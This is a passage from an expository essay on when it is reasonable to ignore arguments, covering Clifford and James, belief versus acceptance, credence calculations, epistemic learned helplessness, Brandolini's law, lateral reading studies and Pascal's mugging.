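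The review also imagines a novice and an expert who know the same thing, where neither can find a flaw in an argument against it. The expert loses her knowledge, but the novice apparently keeps hers, even while she watches the expert lose confidence, which the review says can't be right. Fantl could answer that the expert's failure gives the novice new evidence, much stronger than the argument itself. But then the novice has to care what experts make of the argument, as the review says she should.

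The last objection is that Fantl's principle would permit what Peirce's friend did. Fantl agrees that if a large number of historians said on television that George Washington was not the first US president, a viewer would stop knowing that he was, so she couldn't dismiss what they said. But she does know it before the programme starts, so by Fantl's principle she could change the channel as soon as she learned what was coming, and keep her knowledge by never hearing them. The review calls this "ostrich epistemology".

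Closing her inquiry wouldn't excuse her for avoiding the programme. Under Fatollahi's rule, she may ignore evidence that would make little difference, but the agreement of many historians would make a large difference. She has also already learned from the programme's announcement that they disagree with her, so she has some of the evidence she is trying to avoid by the time she reaches for the remote control.

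## What to believe about arguments left unexamined

Many people who ignore an argument don't have time to examine it, unlike the viewer who changes the channel, who could easily have watched the programme. They still have to decide what to think about the argument's conclusion.

### No time to believe

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford imagined a man who says he is too busy for the long study he would need to judge certain questions competently, or even to understand the arguments. Clifford answered, "Then he should have no time to believe."

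Clifford thought it always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, even in small matters. He argued that every belief affects what a person does later and makes similar beliefs easier to accept. People also pass their beliefs on to others, and someone who is careless about what he believes encourages his friends to be careless about what they tell him. Clifford also thought that nobody can investigate a belief he already holds as fairly as he could if he were in doubt. If so, a busy person who makes up his mind now will judge the arguments less fairly if he finds time for them later.

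Clifford's rule still lets people act on claims they haven't examined. He knew that no one can personally test a hundredth of what humanity knows, and he did not want people to do without the rest. He also said that it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because we get better evidence by acting and watching the results. The busy man can therefore vote or choose a doctor, as long as he doesn't persuade himself that he knows he chose correctly.

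The philosopher William James replied to Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*. He calls a choice between two hypotheses forced if you can't avoid choosing. Whether to go out with or without an umbrella isn't a forced choice, because you can stay at home. But "either accept this truth or go without it" leaves no third possibility. James argued that when a choice is forced and important, both answers seem possible, and the intellect can't settle it, our feelings have to. Leaving the question open is also a decision, he said, and carries the same risk of missing the truth. He gives the example of a man who won't propose to a woman until he is certain she will turn out to be an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

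James distinguished two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, and objected that Clifford put avoiding errors first. A person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that no one gets wounded.

James's argument gives busy people only limited freedom. He was defending belief on questions that the intellect can't, by their nature, decide, such as whether to adopt a religion. A question that someone hasn't had time to study is different, since a month's reading might settle it. James also agreed with Clifford about most scientific questions. Few people needed a theory of X-rays, then newly discovered, so they lost nothing by waiting. He contrasted science with the law courts, which have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. A judge had told him that few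 cases were worth much time, and that the great thing was to decide them on any acceptable principle and get them out of the way. But a judge can rule for one side without being sure that it is right.

### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

James would have found it hard to separate the judge's ruling from the judge's opinion. He held that belief is measured by action, so anyone who forbids us to believe something also forbids us to act as we would if we believed it. If that were true, Clifford couldn't tell the busy man to act on a view without believing it.

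Two later philosophers, L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman, explained how he could by distinguishing believing a claim from accepting it. Cohen, as quoted in *Mind and Supermind*, defines accepting a claim as adopting a policy of including it among one's premises when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The essay, reprinted in 1999, is about agents who have "serious resource limitations" and need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

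Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, distinguishes belief from acceptance. Beliefs normally form by themselves in response to evidence, and people can't change them just because another belief would be more useful. People can choose what to accept, including for practical reasons. A lawyer who believes that her client is guilty may accept that he is innocent while trying the case, but she doesn't have to accept it at brunch with her friends.

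The official can treat policy A in the same way. She can write the budget and instruct her staff on the assumption that A is better than B, while still thinking there is a 1 in 10 chance that it isn't. What she accepts should depend on how much is at stake. With the same credence of 0.9, she might take A for granted when planning a small trial but not when deciding whether to demolish a building. *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* discusses a psychological theory that people demand more evidence before they believe something if being wrong about it would have serious consequences. Lynch, who wrote the paper, thinks the theory probably describes acceptance and not belief.

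This distinction removes much of the disagreement between Clifford and James. Clifford was right that being short of time doesn't entitle anyone to be sure, but a person who has to act can't avoid choosing, as James said. They still disagree about cases where the belief itself affects the outcome. James described a train whose passengers let a few robbers loot them because each is afraid that nobody will support him if he resists. If they all believed that the others would rise with them, they would all resist, and robbers wouldn't try it. Perhaps a brave passenger could stand up while merely accepting that the others will follow, but most people would need to believe it. Such cases have little to do with a shortage of time, though, and the official's belief in A doesn't help make A the better policy.

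Keeping acceptance and belief apart is also difficult in practice. According to Soter, someone who accepts what she doesn't believe must keep noticing where her real belief would influence her thinking, stop it from doing so, and reason from the accepted claim instead. This takes effort, and she is likely to slip when tired or distracted. The official has an easier task because she already thinks that A is probably better. But after a year of assuming that A is better, she may remember it as something she found out. A dated note in the file, recording that she adopted A without reading the memo for B, would help prevent this.

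### What an unread argument does to credence

The busy man can avoid believing either answer, but if he has to act, he needs some idea of how likely each is. Suspending judgment doesn't mean having a credence of one half. For example, a person who has no opinion about whether a stranger's birthday is 4 March shouldn't bet on it at even odds.

Suppose the official knows who wrote the memo and what it is about, and has a credence of 0.9 that A is better. From her experience of similar memos, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this one would turn out to be weak. In that case B's supporters have less to say than she feared, and her credence in A would rise to 0.95. There is a 20 per cent chance that the memo would turn out to be strong, and her credence would fall to 0.70. On average, she expects to end up where she is now:

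0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

If a person's credences obey the rules of probability and she expects to respond to the evidence correctly, her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have after reading an argument, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks a memo is equally likely to leave her at either of two credences that average 0.825, and she is now more confident than that, she ought to lower her credence to 0.825 without opening the memo. A person who says "I'm 90 per cent sure, but I expect I'd be less sure if I read the other side" is already too confident, and someone who expects to be more sure after reading it isn't confident enough.

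So the official can leave the memo unread and keep her credence of 0.9, but that estimate is fragile. A colleague who has read every memo on the subject may also have a credence of 0.9, but the colleague's is much less likely to change next week. This difference doesn't matter if the official is choosing between A and B and either mistake would be equally bad, because she would choose A whether her credence was 0.70 or 0.95.

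Whether the memo is worth reading depends partly on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Suppose acting on A means demolishing a building, which would gain 20 if A is right and lose 80 if it is wrong, while leaving the building alone gains nothing. She should demolish it only if her credence in A is above 0.8. At her credence of 0.9, demolishing it has an expected payoff of 10. If she reads the memo first, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will go ahead with an expected payoff of 15, and a 20 per cent chance that she will leave the building alone. Her expected payoff is then 12, so the memo is worth reading if doing so would reduce her payoff by less than 2. The colleague who has already read everything gains nothing by reading it again.

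The official may be able to say only that her credence is between 0.7 and 0.95. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no plausible decision rule tells people how to act on such a range. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* develops a reply by Sarah Moss, who thinks that people with imprecise credences have to identify with one precise credence in order to decide. Lennertz argues that people do this by accepting a claim about probabilities. The official can accept, for this decision, that the probability is 0.9 without pretending that she has measured it.

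### Arguments one knows about but hasn't read

When the official sets her probability at 0.9, she has to take account of the fact that someone has written a memo for B. How much she learns from this depends on who wrote it. If a trade association pays for a memo against every policy, she learns nothing from the fact that this one exists (its likelihood ratio is 1).

But suppose the author is a retired director who rarely writes to anyone. The official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he would write if B were better and a 20 per cent chance that he would write if A were better. The fact that he wrote therefore favours B by 3 to 1. If her credence in A was 0.9 before she heard of the memo, it should now be 0.75. If he had known about the decision and stayed silent, it should have risen to about 0.95. Since his silence would have supported A, she can't ignore the fact that he has written.

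The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks that knowing about arguments they haven't read should make people less sure of many of their controversial beliefs. In one of his examples, a woman believes that free will is compatible with determinism, having read a dozen articles and a couple of books on free will years ago. In a library, she notices several dozen books on the subject that she has never opened, some of which argue against her view. Fantl (2020), a review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*, summarizes his argument as follows. There is usually a lot of evidence on both sides of a controversial question, so a person who isn't an expert has probably missed some that she couldn't answer. She should therefore be less confident unless she has a reason to discount that evidence, as she would for research on nicotine addiction funded by tobacco companies.

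Ballantyne extends the argument to objections that don't exist. Often it is only an accident of history that nobody has thought of a devastating objection to something we believe. It doesn't help that someone might also have thought of a good reply, because we would then have no idea which of the two was right.

The official's calculation shows when unread books should lower a person's credence. The woman in the library should ask whether she expects that reading them all would make her more or less confident. If she expects them to support her view as much as they undermine it, they make her credence fragile but give her no reason to change it. Someone who has never read a medical paper on smoking can be confident that the papers would support her belief that it causes lung disease, because she knows what doctors say about them.

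But suppose a teacher who shared the woman's view had chosen everything she read. Her credence is 0.8, but given how one-sided her reading was, she expects that the rest of the library would be equally likely to leave her at 0.85 or at 0.45. The average is 0.65, so that should be her credence now. Ballantyne is probably right that many people are in this position, since most of us heard one side first and from people we liked. Their problem is that their reading was one-sided, and they would have nothing to correct if they had read a small but balanced selection.

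Fantl replies differently, by distinguishing two ways of answering an objection. Suppose someone shows you a trick proof that 2 = 1. You have a targeted answer if you can find the error, such as a step that divides by zero. If you can't, you still have a holistic answer as long as everything else you know makes it reasonable to think there is an error. Fantl agrees that people usually lack targeted answers to arguments they haven't read, but he doesn't think Ballantyne has shown that they lack holistic ones. He says he remains comfortable with his own strong controversial beliefs.

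Weighing an unexamined argument against everything else a person knows works well for a supposed proof that 2 = 1, because her other evidence is overwhelming and she knows that such tricks are common. It works less well for whether a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment. A non-economist's evidence about this is mostly what economists think, and if they disagree, she has little else to weigh against the arguments she hasn't read. Fantl says that people have to settle the matter case by case, which seems right, but they have to count the disagreement as part of what they know.

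The case is different when someone has never heard of the argument. Harman, who first published on the dogmatism puzzle, also gave examples in 1973 in which people fail to know something because of evidence they don't have. Some philosophers have concluded that such evidence can also make a belief unjustified. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, objects that Harman would have rejected this. Harman thought of his examples as Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified and true belief but is right partly by luck. If the memo is in a locked drawer and the official has no reason to suspect that it exists, she may be lucky to be right about A, but she can't be blamed for a credence of 0.9.

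### Being convinced too easily

So far the official has assumed that she could judge the memo if she read it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that people often can't judge the arguments they read, and that they should then refuse to be persuaded. Psychologists say that someone has "learned helplessness" when she has stopped trying because nothing she did before made any difference.

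When Alexander was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, and he couldn't believe he had been fooled. Then he read Velikovsky's defenders and changed his mind again, and this went on for several more rounds.

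Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky when he read other unorthodox writers. Several were almost as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't record both the loss of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology said, since he didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself. If someone now offers him a new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

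He says this is the correct Bayesian response. If he finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the credence he started with.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that before reading a strange new argument, a reader has a credence of 0.05 that it is sound, and that sound arguments of this kind convince her 90 per cent of the time. Assume also, for simplicity, that the argument's conclusion is true only if the argument is sound. The table shows what she should think after reading it, depending on how often unsound arguments also convince her.

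| Unsound arguments that convince her | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Credence if convinced | Credence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.32 | 0.006 |

A reader in the top row is wasting her time, like the official whose check is too inaccurate to change her decision. Even the excellent judge in the bottom row should think an argument that has just convinced her is probably unsound, because so few arguments of this kind are sound. But she has good reason to look further, while the other two can reasonably stop.

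Alexander goes further than the table supports when he writes that he would refuse to "admit even the slightest possibility" that his visitor was right. If being convinced is no evidence either way, his probability should stay at 0.05. Dropping it to zero would mean treating a convincing argument as evidence against its own conclusion.

### Whether persuasion is ever worthless

Alexander's likelihood ratio doesn't have to be exactly 1, which would be very unlikely and which he couldn't have known. If unsound arguments convince him at least 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is at most 1.25, because sound ones can't convince him more than 100 per cent of the time. Being convinced can then raise his credence only from 0.05 to about 0.06.

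He could also estimate how often unsound arguments convinced him. If he read five books defending theories that contradicted one another and all five convinced him, at least four of the arguments must have been unsound. Anyone can try this without knowing which theory is true. The result is better evidence of a person's judgment than her own opinion of it, although five books are a small sample and the result applies only to books of that kind.

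There are also reasons to expect that arguments people hear uninvited will often sound convincing even when their conclusions are false. *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that most people who believe in plate tectonics have never looked up the evidence for it. Someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking probably has, if only to attack it, and would win an argument with most of them. Unorthodox ideas that don't sound convincing also attract few supporters, so outsiders seldom hear about them. One contributor to the discussion added that someone known to be easily persuaded will attract people who want to exploit this.

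Critics in the same discussion said that Alexander had confused understanding an argument with being unable to answer it. This seems to be the best objection to his policy, because the ratio depends on what a reader does with an argument as well as on who she is. If she only finds a book plausible, the ratio may be close to 1. If she looks up ten of its references and all ten say what the author claims, the ratio for that result may be much higher, since careless or dishonest authors often fail such a check. She can do this without being an archaeologist, but it takes an afternoon. The objection is therefore a reason to examine some arguments properly, but not to be persuaded by the rest.

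Alexander also limits the policy on Slate Star Codex. He says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most other people should be warier, and that for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, acting on every argument they can't refute is a mistake, though he gives no evidence for that figure. A researcher who applied the policy to her own subject would make a serious mistake, because she could never follow an idea far enough to find out whether it worked.

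### The mistakes it protects

A person who ignores persuasive arguments will keep her old beliefs whether they are true or false. Slate Star Codex mentions that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Someone who grew up believing in astrology could follow Alexander's policy perfectly and keep that belief for life. Like Kelly's dogmatist, she would hold her opinion because of what she happened to hear first.

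Rounding weak likelihood ratios down to 1 also causes errors that add up over time, as does discarding small pieces of counter-evidence. Eight arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise a reader's credence from 0.05 to above one half if the arguments were independent.

Sometimes the policy protects people from a terrible mistake. In a comment on the essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics in the United States wrote that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about nearly everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so we don't know whether he found flaws in the arguments or just refused to be persuaded.

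Alexander is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Once they have made the possibility well known, other people start to consider it. The believer in astrology therefore needs a rule for when to reconsider that doesn't depend on how convincing she finds an argument. She could decide to look at a question again if most of the people who study it change their minds. Her errors would then last only as long as theirs, though that can be a long time.

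### Choosing whom to trust

She therefore has to know who studies the question and what they think. If she can't judge the arguments, she may be just as bad at judging the people who make them. Ballantyne warns that when experts disagree, amateurs can fairly easily find evidence that they themselves are bad at telling which side is more reliable.

In a later post on his second blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander addresses this problem by advising readers to trust experts over their own judgment "to a first approximation". If people disagree about who the experts are, he would trust professors at leading universities, professional associations and other prestigious institutions. But he calls "trust the experts" an extremely exploitable rule, because it gives everyone a reason to pose as an expert or to misreport what experts think.

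His main example is a *New York Times* article which said that only 36 per cent of economists supported school vouchers, and strongly implied that most opposed them. In the underlying survey, 19 per cent opposed them and 46 per cent were unsure or didn't respond. He also thinks trust in experts helped to spread the belief that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, cured Covid. Early on, impressive studies found that it worked, several countries recommended it, and one of its advocates was a specialist who had written a well-regarded textbook. The best of those studies later turned out to be flawed or fraudulent, and better ones found no benefit.

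Even so, finding out what experts think is usually easier than doing their work. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the experts' majority view is right 95 per cent of the time, but one time in five a reader mistakes the minority view for the majority view. If she always adopts what she takes to be the majority view, she is right 77 per cent of the time. If she checks more carefully and makes this mistake only one time in twenty, she is right just over 90 per cent of the time. Anyone can look up the survey behind a newspaper article in a few minutes, whereas judging the economics of school vouchers could take years.

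Doctors can rely on institutions to check some claims for them. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a man who complained that doctors ignore the latest studies and, almost immediately, that between 50 and 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thinks doctors ignore the latest studies because so many studies are wrong. A doctor who can't tell which new studies are sound is better off waiting for organizations that specialize in comparing studies to assess them.

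Someone may find an argument overwhelming even though all the experts reject it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, advises her to acknowledge separately that the evidence seems conclusive to her and that the theory looks like the kind that usually turns out to be false. She doesn't have to resolve the conflict at once. Alexander says he lived for some time with such a "knot" in his beliefs about Atlantis, and did not protest against the archaeologists. He also suggests, in advice Clifford would have approved of, that she ask whether she needs an opinion at all. Nobody needs to be sure, for example, whether a lone gunman killed President Kennedy.

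It is less helpful to the experts themselves. Alexander's post quotes a comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says he gets emails every day from people who wrongly think they have settled P versus NP, a central problem in his field, or overturned quantum mechanics. He could find the mistake in any one email, but he can't write 25,000 words to explain why each is wrong. He says that, as a matter of survival, he has to go by whether the writer seems like an idiot.

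## Claims that are cheap to make and costly to check

Aaronson's correspondents can write an email in minutes, but a full reply to one could take him days. This imbalance is popularly known as Brandolini's law, by which refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated the law in January 2013 after watching a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show, according to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019).

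Brandolini's law says that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it, but nobody measured the factor of ten. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. A false claim about train times takes seconds to refute, and a forger may need months to produce a convincing document. Still, the weaker version should hold, because a person who doesn't care whether a claim is true can skip the research, while anyone who wants to refute it has to do the research and then explain it to people who have heard only the claim.

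When claims take much longer to check than to make, a claimant can exhaust a careful reader. Suppose a claim takes six minutes to write and an hour to check. By writing for four hours a week, one person can produce 40 claims, enough to fill the reader's working week. He can truthfully say that nobody has refuted the claims she doesn't get to, and even if she checks them all, he learns that she will examine whatever he sends. Debaters call the spoken version a Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish, who made more claims in his speaking time than his opponents could answer in theirs.

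### What a filter saves and loses

Suppose 100 claims arrive, 2 of them are sound, and each takes an hour to check fully. The reader could first spend two minutes on each, using a filter that passes 80 per cent of sound claims and 10 per cent of unsound ones. On average, 1.6 sound claims and 9.8 unsound ones would pass, and she would fully check only those.

| Policy | Hours spent | Sound claims found | Hours per sound claim |
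|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Check 15 claims at random | 15 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Filter, then check what passes | 14.7 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Go back and check what failed | 88.6 | 0.4 | 222 |

The filter loses a fifth of the sound claims. Her best policy depends on how much a sound claim is worth to her. She should ignore all 100 claims if a sound one is worth less than about 9 hours of her time, use the filter if it is worth between about 9 and 213 hours, and check all 100 without the filter if it is worth more than that.

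She learns little about any particular claim from the filter. A claim that passes has a 14 per cent chance of being sound, and one that fails still has a chance of about 1 in 220.

A filter also affects what people send. Suppose the claimant spends six minutes on each claim and values having it examined as much as half an hour of his time. If she examines everything, he gains 24 minutes per claim. If only 10 per cent of unsound claims pass her filter, he can expect 3 minutes' worth of benefit from each one for 6 minutes' work, so he should stop sending them. But he could learn what she looks for and imitate it. If 40 per cent of unsound claims pass, she spends about 28 hours for each sound claim she finds. If 80 per cent pass, she spends 52 hours and would do better with no filter.

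### Plausibility and past record

Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books persuaded the young Scott Alexander, published *Worlds in Collision* in 1950. The Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley had protested to the publisher, Macmillan, before reading the book. Some professors threatened to stop using Macmillan's textbooks, and within months the company had transferred the book, a bestseller, to another publisher.

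In the 1960s several social scientists criticized the astronomers, pointing out that some of Velikovsky's predictions had come true, such as that Venus was hot and that Jupiter gave off radio noise. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, defended the astronomers' rejection of Velikovsky in *The Growth of Science in Society* (1967). He argued that scientists can't test every claim, so they have to discard most of the unsound ones by judging how plausible they are given what scientists already believe about nature. Much of this judgment is tacit, so they can't fully explain their reasons. Polanyi liked to cite a table showing that the gestation periods of various animals, in days, were multiples of π, which no scientist would take seriously however many animals it included.

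Polanyi had himself faced such a judgment when Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber dismissed his early theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Other scientists accepted it only decades later. Writing in 1963, he didn't think the mistake could have been avoided, because science needs a prevailing view of how things work and has to be hard on claims that contradict it.

Polanyi's argument is a good defence of the astronomers who didn't read the book. A few successful predictions don't refute it, since a long and bold book will get some right by luck, and a person who hasn't counted the failures can't tell how impressive the successes are. But the argument doesn't justify pressing a publisher to drop the book, because Shapley could have saved his time just by not reading it.

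Mathematicians used a different filter on Louis de Branges of Purdue University. In 1984 he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. The conjecture concerns one-to-one complex functions on a disc of radius 1, written as

z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

and says that the size of the coefficient aₙ is never greater than n. De Branges had announced proofs of famous results before, and they had been wrong. His new proof was part of a very long book manuscript, and few of his American colleagues were willing to work through it. That spring he took it to Leningrad, where a seminar went through the argument with him and confirmed it.

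De Branges's colleagues weren't obviously unreasonable. If they gave the proof a 5 per cent chance of being correct and it would have taken 500 hours to check, they could expect to spend 10,000 hours on such manuscripts for each correct proof. His later announcements that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis didn't convince other mathematicians. But the earlier proof took less work to check in Leningrad, because it went through a stronger conjecture by Isaak Milin, who belonged to the seminar there. There were also quicker tests than reading the manuscript. Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, checked by computer that the inequalities de Branges needed held in many cases, and Richard Askey recognized that they followed from a theorem he and George Gasper had published in 1976.

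The case suggests that a field should have several different ways of filtering claims. If five readers each miss a fifth of sound claims independently, all five will miss a given sound claim only about 3 times in 10,000. But if they all filter by the claimant's record, they will all miss the same fifth.

### Looking at the source first

Many filters depend on features that a claimant can easily fake. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, they compared articles about bullying by the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians. The College broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. In another task, they judged a website about the minimum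 wage that claimed to rely on nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created the site.

| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Time before leaving its first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Traced the wage site to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
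| Time taken, among those who traced it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Most of the historians and students stayed on the College's site and studied its logo, layout and web address. Seven of the ten historians took its references to academic journals as a good sign, and 60 per cent of the students thought the College was more reliable than the Academy. The fact checkers hardly read the article at first. They opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organization, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact checker left the site after eight seconds and had an accurate view of the College in under two minutes.

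The groups were small, and the researchers chose sites whose backers could be found. The tasks also tested whether people could judge a source, which is different from judging an argument, since a lobbyist's argument may be valid. Wineburg and McGrew mention an earlier study in which mathematicians said they ignore a paper's author because knowing who wrote it doesn't help them understand it. This makes sense for someone already reading a proof, but De Branges's colleagues were still deciding whether to start reading his.

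*Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) recommends lateral reading as part of "critical ignoring", its term for choosing what to ignore and where to spend limited attention. It also recommends removing temptations from one's devices and refusing to answer trolls. An earlier article, *Citizens Versus the Internet*, defends restricting one's sources on the grounds that detecting and resisting every attempt at manipulation would take "superhuman ability".

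People seldom check what they see online against other sources unless someone teaches them to. *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better* (Wineburg, 2023) describes a test in which 3,446 American high school students watched a video that supposedly showed ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The students could search the internet, and a few keywords would have led them to articles showing that the video came from Russia, but only three of them found this out.

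Teaching students to check websites seems to help. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high school students whose teachers gave them six one-hour lessons with 228 students in ordinary classes. The taught students improved significantly more, and Wineburg says they nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices relative to their peers. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested 87 college students before and after four one-hour online modules. Before the modules, 3 students left a misleading site about climate change to look elsewhere. Afterwards 67 did, but only 36 of them correctly questioned the site's credibility, while the other 31 trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. This study had no comparison group.

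Shorter lessons may achieve little. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) analysed results from 459 Swedish students. Some had spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop, followed by a class discussion. Three months later, these students were not significantly better at judging news and did not report using digital checking tools more often.

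Searching online can make people's judgments worse. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged news articles, some after being encouraged to search online. In one experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19 per cent more likely to rate false claims as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. It also appeared months after publication, according to CSMaP's *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches Increases the Chances*, so late fact checks don't fully explain it. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, so it seems to have made them more trusting without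 making them better at telling true from false.

These findings are compatible with the fact checkers' success, because the fact checkers investigated the organization and knew which search results to trust. Someone who searches for the claim itself may only find more sites repeating it. A quick filter helps only people who can use it well, and students who have learned only to open another tab may be more confident without being more accurate.

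### When scientists may ignore dissent

Scientists sometimes face objections from companies that would lose money if the public accepted their findings. In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that such dissent can hold back knowledge, because scientists spend their time answering it and may soften their conclusions for fear of attack. They proposed four conditions that are together enough to make dissent from a hypothesis harmful in this way:

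- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards of the field.
- It is intolerant of risks to producers, at the expense of risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Suppose regulators are deciding whether a pesticide causes cancer. The manufacturer loses sales if they wrongly conclude that it does, and farm workers fall ill if they wrongly conclude that it doesn't. If the manufacturer pays for a study that uses too few animals to detect the disease, the study would probably meet all four conditions.

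Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that no one has found criteria that reliably identify illegitimate dissent. Scientists disagree about what the standards of their field require, and standards sometimes improve because somebody broke them. People can also reasonably disagree about how to balance risks to producers against risks to the public, so a dissenter who weighs them differently need not be doing bad science. De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry that attempts to identify and discredit bad dissent will discourage valuable dissent too. They would put more effort into making scientists trustworthy and openly debating the values behind a policy.

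Biddle and Leuschner give a plausible account of how dissent does damage, but their conditions are a poor way to decide which objections to ignore, because somebody has to read a study carefully to know whether it violates the field's standards, and by then they have done most of the work of checking it. Their first condition also needs care, since high stakes are normally a reason to check an objection.

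Repetition is easier to recognize. If a scientist has answered an objection and someone sends it again without mentioning the answer, she can reply with a link to it and go back to work. She doesn't need to know who paid for the objection or whether its author is sincere. This policy also avoids much of what worries de Melo-Martín and Intemann, because it doesn't discredit anybody and doesn't apply to new objections.

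### Buying attention with a large number

Whoever wrote the official's memo had a reason to exaggerate the stakes. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary notation. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version (2009), the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he hands over the wallet because the expected value of doing so, as he calculates it, is higher than that of keeping it.

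If a reader checks every claim with enough expected value, a claimant can get her to check almost anything by exaggerating the stakes. Suppose checking takes an hour and she gives a claim one chance in a billion of being true. Under that rule, she should check it if he says it is worth more than a billion hours, and he can make the number as large as he likes.

One reply is that her credence should fall as the claimed prize rises. If it halves each time the mugger adds a zero, the expected value still grows fivefold, so her credence has to fall at least tenfold each time to stop that growth. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why it might fall that fast. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the chance that she is one of them should shrink roughly in proportion to N. Yudkowsky later objected that if N is large enough, no evidence could convince her, even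 if the mugger tore open the sky, because she would always think it likelier that she was hallucinating. Hanson's reason also doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers the whole reward to Pascal.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more ordinary reason in 2011. Suppose that before hearing a claim, the reader expects its value to be around 0, give or take 1. The claimant's estimate is X, and its likely error is as large as X itself. If both uncertainties follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, her new estimate should be

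X / (1 + X²)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. Beyond a certain point, the bigger the claim, the less she expects. The result depends on her belief that huge values are extremely rare, and in some fields, such as medical discovery, they may not be rare enough.

Another reply is that utility has an upper limit. If nothing could be worth more than a million hours to her, a claim with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true is never worth more than about four seconds of her time. But the right limit is hard to determine. If it is a trillion hours, the mugger can still get 1,000 hours of her time. And someone whose utility is already close to the limit will hardly care whether she saves a billion more people or a trillion.

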